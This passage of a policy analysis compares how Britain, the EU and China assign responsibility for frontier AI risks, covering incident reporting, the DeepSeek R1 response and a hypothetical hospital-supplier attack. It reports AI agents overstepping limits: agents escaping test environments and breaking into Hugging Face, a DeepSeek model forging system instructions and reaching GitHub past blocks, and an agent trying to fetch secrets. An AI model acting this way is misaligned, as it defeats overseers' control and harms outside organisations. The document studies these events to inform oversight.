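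These questions are good but quite basic. Fourteen weeks after confirming that the companies had briefed it, the Commission was still asking how many incidents there had been. Part of the delay was reasonable, since the Office had to start with general questions to many companies and then read the answers. But the OpenAI agents got from a test environment into Hugging Face within days, and a regulator that takes three months to count the incidents can do little about the next one while it is happening.

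As far as is publicly known, the Commission is still collecting information. By late November it had not announced a formal investigation, a finding against either company or a fine. Virkkunen has said that an investigation is possible. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to see the process through, and if necessary to impose fines and remove models from the market.

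The same letter argues that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, so the EU needs the capacity to check. The Commission seems to agree. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), it is building secure test environments where it can examine the most advanced models itself. Once those are running, European officials will be able to do some of what AISI already does, but with a right to insist on access.

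### Whether the AI Act covers a test

OpenAI and Anthropic could argue that the AI Act does not apply to the July incidents. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The incidents happened during tests, and several legal experts think the exemption covers them.

The Commission reads the Act differently. An official accepted that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but said the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, expects this broad interpretation to cause the first legal clashes with the companies.

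Each reading has some support. The exemption exists so that engineers can experiment without a regulator's approval, and lawmakers could have excluded experiments that go wrong but did not. But the exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and Hugging Face's systems were live. A company would answer that it never meant to test anything there. The Commission could reply that the Act protects the public from a model's effects, which are the same whether or not the developer intended them.

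The Commission can also argue from the Act's timetable. A developer has to notify the Commission about a model with systemic risk well before release, so lawmakers cannot have intended it to know nothing about the model until then. But this argument is limited, because a duty to announce a model is much narrower than a duty to keep it under control during tests.

A company testing a model that it already sells in the EU can hardly rely on an exemption for work done before the model reaches the market. The dispute is mainly about unreleased models, which are often a company's most capable ones.

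The official's reading also requires an effect on the EU market. Hugging Face is an American company with users worldwide, so the Commission can make a plausible case, but the case would be stronger if the victim were based in the EU. This may be one reason the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November which incidents had occurred in Europe.

The legal experts' reading would, oddly, make the AI Office's powers depend on whether a model was already on the market. Suppose an agent escapes from a test in California and shuts down the booking system of a hospital in Lyon. French police could investigate a computer crime, but the AI Office would have no power to ask the developer what had gone wrong, because the model was not yet on the market. If the company released the same model there a week later and it caused the same damage, the Office could demand the test results and ask the company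 to withdraw the model.

AISI works with unreleased models by agreement, so it does not need to show that they are on any market. The July incidents made this advantage much more important. AISI usually gets to see a model at the stage when its developer knows least about what it will do, which is also when the law is weakest.

### What Beijing can learn about American models

Chinese regulators have more power over domestic developers than either the Commission or AISI has over anyone, but that power was of no use to them in July. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the CAC has no application from them to refuse and no local office to visit. Chinese officials probably learned about the Hugging Face attack from published reports, unless the intelligence services found out more.

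The September version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework describes models breaking out of tests and into real systems, and a committee can write a sensible general warning about that from public sources. But an official cannot learn from public sources which flaws Mythos has found in the software that Chinese banks use. The Chinese government had no legal means of examining Mythos when Chen Yixin named it as a threat.

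The UK can test Chinese models more easily because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with enough computing power can test such a model without asking the developer or a regulator. AISI found, for example, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 could bypass the limits of a test. American companies don't publish the weights of their strongest models, so Chinese officials can't test those models in the same way. Testing Chinese models may become harder for AISI if more Chinese developers follow Alibaba in holding back their weights.

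The Commission is the only one of the three that has claimed a legal right to answers from both American and Chinese developers. Virkkunen said that every company had replied to the first requests, which presumably includes the Chinese ones. If the replies are informative, the AI Office will know things about Chinese companies' safety practices that AISI can't learn from model weights, such as how they monitor customers. It may also have information about American companies that the Chinese government would want.

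### What would settle the question

The answers to the November questions should provide the first useful evidence. If OpenAI and Anthropic tell the Commission about incidents they had not already disclosed, the legal demand will have produced information that voluntary cooperation had not. If they only repeat what they have published, the Commission will have spent months obtaining public information. Outsiders could judge this if the Commission published just the number of incidents and the date it learned of each.

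A refusal would be even more informative. So far no developer has openly refused to answer the AI Office, and the Office has not had to order access to an unreleased model. If it did so after another escape, and the developer relied on the exemption for testing, the EU's Court of Justice would have to decide how early the Act's protection begins. If the court ruled for the company, the Commission would depend on voluntary access during tests, much as AISI does now.

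The UK's approach will be tested by the next model with security implications that the White House would prefer to keep within the United States. Access to an ordinary model proves very little. Narayan's confidence will look justified if AISI receives the sensitive model before release. Otherwise, the British government will need either a law that developers take seriously or something else to offer that the US government wants.

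## Who acted when DeepSeek R1 appeared

The access disputes of 2026 mostly concerned American models that their developers had held back. Governments had faced the opposite problem in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a Chinese start-up founded in 2023, published a capable model called R1 that anyone could download. No European government appears to have tested it before its release.

R1 is a reasoning model, which means it works through a problem in steps before answering. DeepSeek claimed that it matched OpenAI's o1 and had cost only $5.6 million to train, according to Christakis and Raj (2026), in *DeepSeek One Year Later*. The company released R1 on 20 January. On 27 January, as the DeepSeek app overtook ChatGPT in Apple's American app store, the chipmaker Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value. (Christakis and Raj treat that second date as the release date.)

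### Why open weights leave a risk owner with little to do

The developer of a closed model runs it on its own servers, so a government that can persuade or compel the developer can change the model for everyone. R1 had open weights, so an order to DeepSeek could affect its app and website but not the copies people had downloaded. Narayan told Parliament in December 2025 that open releases may also let malicious actors remove a model's safeguards and retrain it for harmful purposes (Westminster Brief).

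Because R1's weights are open, people can run it on their own computers, which largely removes the privacy risk of sending conversations to servers in China. India's technology minister suggested hosting the model on Indian servers after security checks. But an attacker would also want a private copy, because no company can see the requests or close the account. A privacy regulator and an AI testing body could therefore reasonably give opposite advice about downloading R1.

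The government body responsible for a dangerous AI capability has to do most of its work before the model's weights are public, by testing the model and persuading or ordering the developer to delay release. After that, it can mainly help likely victims protect themselves.

### Europe's privacy regulators moved first

Christakis and Raj record this sequence in the EU:

| Date in 2025 | Body | Action |
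| --- | --- | --- |
| 28 January | Garante, Italy's data protection authority | Asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored them in China |
| 29 January | Ireland's Data Protection Commission | Asked about Irish users' data |
| 30 January | Garante | Ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
| 14 February | Several German data protection authorities | Began a coordinated investigation |
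| 6 May | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Asked DeepSeek to comply with EU law or remove its app from German stores |
| 21 May | Greece's data protection authority | Ordered DeepSeek to appoint an EU representative, which it did a week later |
| 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner | Reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against DeepSeek two days after questioning it. DeepSeek had replied that it had never entered the Italian market and that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and it had removed its app from Italian stores. But its website still worked for registered users, so the Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), concluded that the company was serving Italians. The order cites an incomplete privacy policy available only in English, storage of data in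 China and the lack of an EU representative. It does not mention cyber attacks or weapons, which are outside the Garante's responsibilities.

The other authorities had less effect. A year after the Irish request, there was no public information about what followed it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, met on 11 February. According to its minutes (EDPB, 2025), members extended their ChatGPT task force to AI enforcement generally, made it the forum for coordination on DeepSeek, and created a quick response team for urgent cases. Each authority kept its own powers.

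The Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025) argued that DeepSeek was illegally transferring personal data to China. The commissioner sent Apple and Google notices asking them to review the app, but the notices could not oblige them to remove it, and they left it in their German stores. Christakis and Raj doubt the legal argument because, under the EDPB's guidelines, a foreign company collecting data directly from users is not a "transfer".

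Belgium, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic also protected their own systems by banning DeepSeek from official devices or state administration, and the Danish parliament banned it from its work devices. The Dutch government cited espionage. These bans could stop officials from pasting confidential documents into the chatbot, but they did not limit what criminals could do with R1.

Citing an internal document, Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 29 January in *China's DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* that the AI Office was monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. The Office also worried that competitors would cut back on safety to release models faster. This is good evidence that somebody in Brussels was thinking about more than privacy, although the Commission had not published the document.

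The Office could do little about these concerns, because the AI Act's duties for model providers would not apply for another six months, and the power to enforce them would not begin until a year after that. It could watch and ask DeepSeek to cooperate. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, nevertheless told Kroet that people could be "reassured" that services offered in the EU would respect its rules, because the EU had the AI Act. He added that he was not yet talking about an investigation.

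### Britain left the choice to users

Peter Kyle, then UK technology secretary, called what was coming out of DeepSeek "fantastic" but had no plans to download the app. In an interview reported by Walters, Maitlis and Goodall in *DeepSeek*, he said people had to make their own choices because "we haven't had time to fully understand it". He would not say whether the government was investigating.

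On 10 February a Foreign Office minister, Baroness Chapman, answered a question in Parliament about DeepSeek's links with the Communist Party, its censorship and its possible military uses. She replied that using it was "a personal choice" and that the public should be alert to the risks of any new AI model (Westminster Brief). The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, does not appear to have issued an order like Italy's.

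The UK government did not announce a general ban on DeepSeek on official devices. When an MP asked about one, the Cabinet Office minister Abena Oppong-Asare pointed to departments' existing security standards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2025). She gave much the same answer in March, after Australia had ordered its departments to remove DeepSeek. At least one British department, the Department for Work and Pensions, had gone further by May, prohibiting access to DeepSeek while still permitting some other chatbots, according to Christakis and Raj.

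Ministers came closest to naming an owner for the risks from R1's capabilities in late February. A peer asked what assessment the government had made of DeepSeek's risk to national security. Lord Vallance, then science minister, replied that AISI tests advanced AI systems "wherever they come from, and whether open or closed" (Parallel Parliament's *National Security* (2025)). He did not say whether AISI had tested R1. The day before, when asked about attacks using cheap open models, he had also named the Central AI Risk Function, which keeps the government's register of AI risks (Westminster Brief).

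AISI does not appear to have published an evaluation of R1. It probably tested the model, because in July 2026 it referred to internal evaluations of open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and R1 was the most talked-about of those models. AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models later in 2025, under a White House plan that requires federal testing of frontier AI from China (TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*).

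### China's leaders treated DeepSeek as an asset

On the day DeepSeek released R1, its founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting where Premier Li Qiang heard comments on the government's annual work report. Xi Jinping met business leaders in February. He urged those in AI to keep a "sense of national duty", according to GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel*. Local governments meanwhile began building DeepSeek's open models into their own systems. Both the meetings and the local governments' use of the models were public.

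Reports about controls on DeepSeek's staff are less well supported. In March 2025 journalists reported that some employees had to hand in their passports. NDTV's *DeepSeek asks staff not to leave China, takes away passports* cites three unnamed sources for the explanation that this was meant to prevent leaks of confidential data. It was not clear whether the company or the government had imposed the limits, or how many people they affected (The Decoder's *China's Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang had warned leading AI figures against visiting the United States, though there was no official ban.

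In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that similar limits had spread to other private companies. Its report also relied on anonymous sources, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek answered requests for comment (Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*).

If the travel reports are right, Chinese officials were trying to keep DeepSeek's knowledge in the country while the company released its finished model worldwide. That makes sense as industrial policy, since the people who can build the next model are more valuable than a copy of the last one. The reports don't show whether any official had asked if R1 could help with a biological or cyber attack. DeepSeek's chatbot was subject to the registration rules, but the published tests for registration focus on content.

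### Did anyone own the dangerous capabilities?

Critics can argue that Western governments dealt with data protection and Chinese influence while nobody visibly took responsibility for the danger posed by R1's capabilities, and the record mostly supports this view. Every binding measure in Europe up to June 2025 concerned personal data or the security of official systems. The AI Office listed misuse as a risk but had no power to act, and British ministers described AISI's general role without reporting any findings.

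Researchers outside government ran some of the earliest public safety tests of R1. A team from the technology company Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated attack to test R1's safeguards with harmful prompts, and the model failed to block any of them, according to FM magazine's *DeepSeek use comes with significant security risks, research finds*. This shows that R1 was easy to misuse, but its answers may still have been of little use to an attacker. Finding out how much they helped required tests of the model's abilities.

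Later evidence makes it plausible that R1 was not dangerous enough to need a stronger response, at least for cyber attacks. In July 2026 AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's much newer Kimi K3 on a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks on exploiting flaws in a browser component, it never gained full control of the target, which the strongest models did in about half. R1 was 18 months older and would almost certainly have done worse.

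Governments were probably right not to treat R1 as an emergency. But Kyle could hardly have known this in January 2025, when he said the government had not had time to understand the model. A risk owner could have reached the same result by testing R1, deciding that the remaining danger was acceptable and saying so. Even if AISI tested R1 in private, the public could not tell who had decided that the remaining danger was acceptable.

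The reply also gets weaker with each release. AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, compared with six to ten months for those released from January to September 2025. The gap is narrowing even though closed models are improving quickly. A published model can also become more dangerous after release if somebody gives it better tools or further training, so a reassuring first test may not stay valid.

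### If another R1 appeared now

A privacy regulator would probably still move first, even though the AI Office has had the powers described in JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) since August 2026. The Garante could build its case by reading a privacy policy and checking whether a website worked, whereas finding out what a model can do takes expert testing.

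The Office might also get no advance warning. Regnier told the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons that DeepSeek had shown "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". If such a model stayed below the EU's compute threshold, the Office would have to designate it based on its capabilities. The European Commission has indicated that autonomy and tool use can be decisive for models that run agents. Publishing the weights would not exempt the developer from the extra duties, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek*. But people might already have downloaded the model by the time the Office had examined it.

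Kimi K3 shows how little time governments could have to act before a model's weights are released. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment on 23 July, four days before that deadline. Even if the European Commission's powers had already begun and it had written to Moonshot on launch day, the usual ten working days for a reply would have ended on 30 July, so the Commission would have needed to use the exception for urgent cases.

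A developer might also deny that EU law applies to it, as DeepSeek did in its answer to Italy. That would be a weak argument for a model that anyone in Europe can download, but defeating it would not make a company with few European assets pay a fine. "Even if they fine them, are they going to pay?" one of Kroet's interviewees asked in January 2025.

South Korea's experience is more encouraging. DeepSeek admitted to the country's privacy regulator that it had overlooked Korean law, suspended new downloads in February 2025 and returned to the app stores ten weeks later with changes to its service. Christakis and Raj attribute this partly to DeepSeek's interest in the Korean market and partly to the reputation of the regulator, which had once ordered the destruction of AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. The EU's AI Office has not yet had time to earn such a reputation.

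The next strong open-weight release from China should show how much has changed. The most useful evidence would be how long before or after the weights became public the Office first asked the developer about cyber or biological capabilities. The letters it sent to several Chinese companies in August 2026 do not settle this, because they were part of a general survey of more than 30 firms. If the Office classed a model below the computing threshold as a systemic risk, or got a developer to delay publishing its weights, that would be a clear change from 2025. Beijing may hear of such a release before Brussels does, because Chinese companies have had to register exports of core AI technology since October 2026.

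## Who must be told of a serious incident, and who takes charge

When an AI system is causing harm, someone has to be told and take charge within hours. In the UK and the EU, the body that knows most about AI models would not lead the response. AISI tests models, but another part of the British government would take charge, and the EU's AI Office would leave most of the response to member states. China's Cyberspace Administration (CAC) has some role in both overseeing models and handling incidents, since it registers chatbots and receives reports of serious cyber incidents.

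### Britain's lead departments and COBR

For most emergencies, the UK deliberately gives assessment and response to the same department. Under the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies*, a lead department has to watch for a risk, assess it, try to prevent it, plan for it, run the national response and organise the recovery. Its secretary of state answers to Parliament. The Cabinet Office decides which department leads on what.

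The published list dates from August 2023 and covers 46 types of emergency, from drought to dam failures. None of them is an AI incident, although the government left a few types off the list for reasons of national security. For essential services, the lead depends on what has stopped working rather than why. The health department leads if hospitals in England are disrupted, and the environment department leads if the water supply fails. An AI incident would therefore usually have a leader, but one with expertise in hospitals or water rather than AI models. (The list also puts DSIT in charge of telecoms failures, and DSIT no longer exists.)

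This makes sense during a hospital outage, when finding patients another hospital is more urgent than explaining the model's behaviour. It works less well if one agent disrupts hospitals, banks and trains at the same time, or if an agent has copied itself onto servers around the country but nothing has failed yet. When the lead is unclear, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on which department to choose and coordinates the response in the meantime. AISI is in the same department, so its advice should at least reach the right officials.

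The most serious emergencies go to COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), the emergency committee of ministers and officials. The government's handbook for them is the Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book*. When a crisis affects many parts of national life, the Cabinet Office coordinates the response and manages COBR, while a lead department stays in place to deal with the main impact, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*. ITPro's *Government slammed for ‘complacent’ cyber resilience stance* reports that a House of Lords committee wants a cabinet minister appointed solely for national resilience.

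The National Risk Register, the public version of a secret government assessment, has treated AI mainly as a long-term problem. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. Dan Jarvis, the security minister, made no commitment and replied that the 2025 edition referred to AI as a "chronic risk" (Westminster Brief). The government assesses chronic risks separately, in its *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which covers 26 of them. The register concentrates on acute risks, those that could become an emergency.

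The July 2026 edition of the government's register added seven risks, including several cyber threats. According to Defence Online (2026), that edition treats AI as making cyber attacks more sophisticated and more common, rather than as one of the seven. Treating AI as a chronic risk is reasonable for its effects on jobs, but less so for an agent that can break into a company within days, as OpenAI's did in July.

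The November cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) illustrates how the British system works in practice. The department announced on 27 November that some online services were disrupted, and later confirmed the attack. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports that the DWP worked with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the Government Cyber Coordination Centre to investigate and restore services. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, told the department to commission an expert review and asked the Cabinet Secretary to check other departments' defences.

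The victim ran its own recovery with help from cyber specialists, and the prime minister gave orders. Benefit payments continued, and the DWP said it had no evidence that customers' data had been lost. But this was probably an attack by people using AI tools, a kind of attack that cyber specialists know how to handle. It did not show what officials would do if nobody was directing the AI.

### Plans for AI agents and a Bill still in Parliament

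The plans for AI agent incidents that Narayan announced on 12 October 2026 are meant for that situation. Officials would need to quickly find out what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected. The Cabinet Office was developing the plans with the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS). These bodies know about AI and networks, but Narayan did not mention the health, transport or environment departments, which would lead the response if an agent disrupted their services.

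In the same statement, Narayan said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could deal with near misses, in which an agent does something dangerous without causing serious harm. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected that the announcement contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She added that incident reporting might apply only to the victims, the operators of essential services.

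Her last point matters most, because a hospital may report that its computers have failed without knowing that an AI agent is responsible. The developer can see what the agent did from its logs.

The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill mainly concerns the victims of cyber incidents. The version introduced in November 2025 would give the organisations it covers 24 hours to notify their regulator and the NCSC of a significant incident, and 72 hours to send a fuller report, according to Hunton's *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament* (2025). Regulators could also designate a company as a critical supplier and require it to meet security standards. If national security were threatened, a minister could order organisations covered by the Bill to take measures such as separating a high-risk network from the rest.

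Part of Polo's criticism was soon out of date. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it learn how AI cyber incidents happen, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow (Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The Lords added a clause on AI agents, and the Commons debated the Bill again in November, but it had not become law by the 30th. IBTimes UK reports that ministers were also planning an amendment requiring a review of whether the Bill should cover government services. Without that change, the new reporting duty might not apply to an attack like the one on the DWP.

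The new clause lets the government gather information when a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent causes an incident. According to Miller in *Cyber security*, when the MP Chi Onwurah asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller, whose company HelmGuard has a commercial interest in the subject, complains that reporting near misses remains voluntary. He describes how HelmGuard's defences stopped one of its own agents that was trying to fetch secrets from the company's live systems. The clause would not have covered this because nothing was harmed.

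Miller is right that near misses are the best early warning. But his company also found agents skipping reviews and changing colleagues' code, and if every firm had to report that, officials would have too many reports to read. A narrower duty would be more useful, such as one covering agents that escape a restricted environment or try to obtain passwords. It would also have to apply to developers, because many of these events happen during their tests.

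Other proposals would have changed who takes charge. One peer proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Another wanted a single regulator, an Office for Cyber Resilience, but the government was resisting this, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. In May the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed letting a minister shut down an AI system, or the data centre running it, if it posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and could have challenged an order in the High Court. Eleven MPs supported the idea but the government did not endorse it (Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The power would have been useful only against an agent running in Britain.

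Burnham wants developers to report incidents promptly, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. As of early December 2026, he is asking companies to do this, but British law does not require it.

### Reports to Brussels and decisions in national capitals

The EU puts a duty on the developer. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, "as appropriate", to national authorities. The European Commission says the Office has been receiving information from providers since August 2025. The Act does not cover a state's use of AI purely for national security.

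The Act does not define undue delay in hours or days for model providers. The Code of Practice, which most of the large developers have signed, sets a deadline for each type of harm:

| Harm | First report due |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cyber security breach, including theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
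| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was involved. The company must provide an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Companies have longer to report a death than a power cut, perhaps because it can take time to work out whether a chatbot's advice contributed to someone dying.

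These deadlines suit a regulator that wants to learn from an incident more than an official who has to stop one. The word "irreversible" may also exclude some serious disruptions from the two-day deadline. If an agent shuts down a hospital's computers for three days and engineers then restore them, the disruption is arguably reversible, so the company would probably have five days to report it under the cyber security category instead. A company that does not know what its agents have done, like Anthropic before its July review, cannot report it.

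Victims have a shorter deadline under a separate EU law, the 2022 cyber security directive NIS2. Hospitals and other important organisations it covers must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and normally a final report within a month. These reports go to a national cyber security authority or response team, not to the AI Office, so the national authority may know about an incident at a hospital on the first day, before the AI Office does.

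If an incident is too large for one country, officials can use EU-CyCLONe, a network of the national authorities that manage cyber crises. ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, is its secretariat. Members compare their assessments of the incident and prepare advice for political leaders. A separate network connects the technical response teams. Neither network can order a developer to switch off a model.

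The Council's Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements, which the EU also used during the Covid-19 pandemic, sit above them. The country chairing the Council, Ireland in December 2026, can activate the arrangements and call together governments, EU institutions and experts to agree on a common response. COBR is partly comparable, but its ministers belong to one government and can give orders to their own departments, whereas the Irish chair could not, for example, tell a hospital in Munich to divert its ambulances.

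Member states take charge of caring for patients, because the EU treaties leave the organisation of health care to them. The AI Office still deals with the developer, but national and regional authorities decide what hospitals, police and emergency services do. Article 55 does not specify when a report to national authorities is "appropriate", so a company worried about its liability might not send one, though a cautious company would.

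### China's deadlines are in hours

China requires reports much sooner. The CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, which took effect on 1 November 2025, apply to organisations that run networks or provide online services in mainland China. The Measures sort incidents into four grades, and organisations must report any incident above the lowest grade.

An operator of critical infrastructure must tell the police and the body that protects its sector within one hour. Central Party and government organs must tell their own cyber office within two hours, and other organisations must tell the provincial cyberspace office within four hours. For an incident in one of the two highest grades, the sector body must pass the report to the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security within half an hour, while a provincial office must pass it to the CAC within one hour. The organisation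 can send some details later, and must complete a full review within 30 days of dealing with the incident.

An engineer who has to write a report within an hour has less time to stop the attack. The duty falls on the organisation whose network is affected and, like the British Bill, does not directly require a foreign developer to explain what its agent has done.

The CAC would then coordinate the response to a serious cyber incident. A 2017 emergency plan gives it this role and allows for a national command headquarters in the most serious cases. In February 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued a new national plan for all kinds of emergencies, which added AI security to emergency planning alongside cyber and data security. Local governments handle most emergencies under this plan, and higher levels of government take over as the damage grows. The plan does not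 appear to name a lead body for AI incidents, though the CAC would have the strongest claim to lead if the incident also involved a network.

The public may hear nothing, because the 2025 measures do not require public disclosure. Colville points out that American federal law has no complete disclosure requirement either, but the public first learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from the company itself, before OpenAI published its account. He considers disclosure by victims less reliable in China. He also reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai removed a public list of software flaws found by its GLM-5.3 model and said future findings would go through state databases.

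Chinese developers publish some of their problems. DeepSeek has reported that a model reached the code-sharing site GitHub after its developers had blocked other routes. It also reported that the model tried to forge system instructions and brought down internal systems. Colville found no case in the companies' technical papers of an agent escaping a properly secured test environment or attacking an outside organisation. This is mildly reassuring, but companies decide what to put in those papers. An event that damaged only a company's own test servers might also be too minor for the reporting measures, so officials could miss the same early warnings as in Britain.

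### An attack on a hospital supplier

Suppose a company supplies the software that sends blood-test results to hospitals in England, Germany and China. An American developer is running an agent on its own servers, using a model it also sells in the EU. The agent breaks into the supplier's systems and deletes files the software needs. By mid-morning, surgeons are cancelling operations because they can't get results.

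The case is hypothetical, but suppliers are a known weak point. The UK Government's *Cyber Security Resilience Bill Policy Statement* cites the June 2024 attack on Synnovis, which ran blood tests for London hospitals, to show how much health services depend on online technology. In October, Narayan called a major attack like Australia's recent healthcare breach "likely, if not inevitable" in Britain, ITPro reported.

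The table shows who would be told and who would decide during the first day, as the rules stand in December 2026. "No rule" means the AI and cyber security rules described here do not cover the step.

| Step | England | Germany | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplier reports the attack | No rule, unless it is already a regulated provider | National cyber agency within 24 hours, if NIS2 covers the supplier | Provincial cyberspace office, usually within 4 hours |
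| Hospitals report the disruption | Health regulator within 72 hours | National cyber agency within 24 hours, if NIS2 covers them | Within 1 hour if critical infrastructure, otherwise usually 4 |
| Developer reports its agent's role | No rule | AI Office, probably within 5 days | No rule |
| Government orders the developer to stop the agent | No rule | No rule for an immediate order; the Commission can request restrictions | No rule that reaches the developer |
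| Someone takes charge of patient care | Health department, with the Cabinet Office if the crisis spreads | Mainly the state governments | Local government, then higher levels if it worsens |
| Someone warns the other two countries | No rule | No rule, though EU members warn one another | No rule |

Data protection law may separately require the supplier to tell its hospitals about a breach of patient records, but the supplier could not tell them about an agent it had not identified.

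China has the earliest deadlines, so its officials should know by lunchtime that hospitals have lost their blood-test results. They can also block the agent's connection from abroad. But the developer has no duty to tell them what happened, and the Chinese police cannot visit its offices. The German hospitals' reports may arrive that evening. The AI Office has the best legal claim to an explanation from the developer, but may not get one until the following week.

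In England, the first legal deadline is the 72 hours hospitals have to report the incident, although in practice they would call for help much sooner. The Bill's 24-hour rule would shorten this deadline, and would apply to the supplier if the regulator had designated that supplier as critical. The health department would know how to handle cancelled operations, because it has had to plan for this kind of disruption, but it might not know whom to ask about an AI model.

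In the UK, the EU and China, stopping the agent depends on its developer. The quickest way would probably be to phone the developer, and AISI may be best placed to do so because its staff already work with the developers' engineers. But someone first has to suspect that an AI agent is involved and tell AISI. The new National Agentic Security Unit could do this, though the government has not said whether hospitals or their suppliers would have to contact it.

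The gap in the last row of the table may be the hardest to fix. If AISI identified the agent at noon, these rules would not require Britain to tell the German or Chinese authorities. British officials would very likely call the German authorities anyway. But Telecompaper reports that, under the government's October proposals, the Bill would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. A British regulator could then send what it had learned under the Bill to Germany, but not to China.

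## One owner or several, and whether a promoter of AI can also guard against it

In the hospital case, the health department would know about cancelled operations, the NCSC about networks and AISI about the model. A government could put one body in charge of AI risk, or leave the expertise spread across several bodies and try to make them work together. Either way, it has to decide whether the officials who guard against AI risk should also promote AI, as they often do in the UK, the EU and China.

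### The case for one owner

The UK has at least 13 regulators whose remits relate to AI but none dedicated to it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. If a single body owned the risk, Parliament would know whom to blame for a failure. That body could also act without waiting for other regulators to agree, and the few people able to test a frontier model could work in one place.

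Bias shows how a risk can be left without a clear owner when several bodies share responsibility for AI. When Rishi Sunak founded the institute in 2023, he wanted it to study risks from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. Peter Kyle removed bias from its work in February 2025. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for such harms, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle had left them to other teams in a department that no longer exists, whereas a single owner of all AI harms would have had no other body to pass them to.

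The July 2026 reorganisation also made it less clear who is responsible for policy on AI regulation. Verdict reported that responsibility would go to the business department, BIST. But when Liam Byrne asked about the government's approach to AI regulation in September, Kanishka Narayan replied as a Cabinet Office minister. Narayan has posts in both departments, so the uncertainty will matter more if a future prime minister gives those posts to different people.

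Creating a single owner would mean another reorganisation. Dunlop warns that the full cost of such changes, including lost productivity, can reach hundreds of millions of pounds.

### The case for several

Industries use AI in very different ways. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body could lack the specialist knowledge needed in fields such as healthcare and legal services, and might impose one approach on all of them. This is a strong objection to one regulator for every AI product, but it is weaker for frontier models, because a model that can break into networks is dangerous whichever industry its customers work in.

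Not all existing regulators thought they needed new laws. The Information Commissioner's Office told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. At a hearing in February 2026, regulators warned the same committee that legal powers alone would not be enough. Regulators have an interest in keeping their remits, but they are also well placed to know what they lack.

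Several owners can give a government a second chance to notice a mistake. DeepSeek had no base in the EU, so any national data protection authority could act against it. Italy's authority issued an order within days, while Ireland's had produced no public result a year later. If Ireland's authority had been the only owner, there might have been no order.

But these authorities were all looking at personal data. A second body can catch the first one's mistake only if it examines the same risk. In the water utility case, the AI testers and the water regulator look at different things, so neither would necessarily notice what the other missed.

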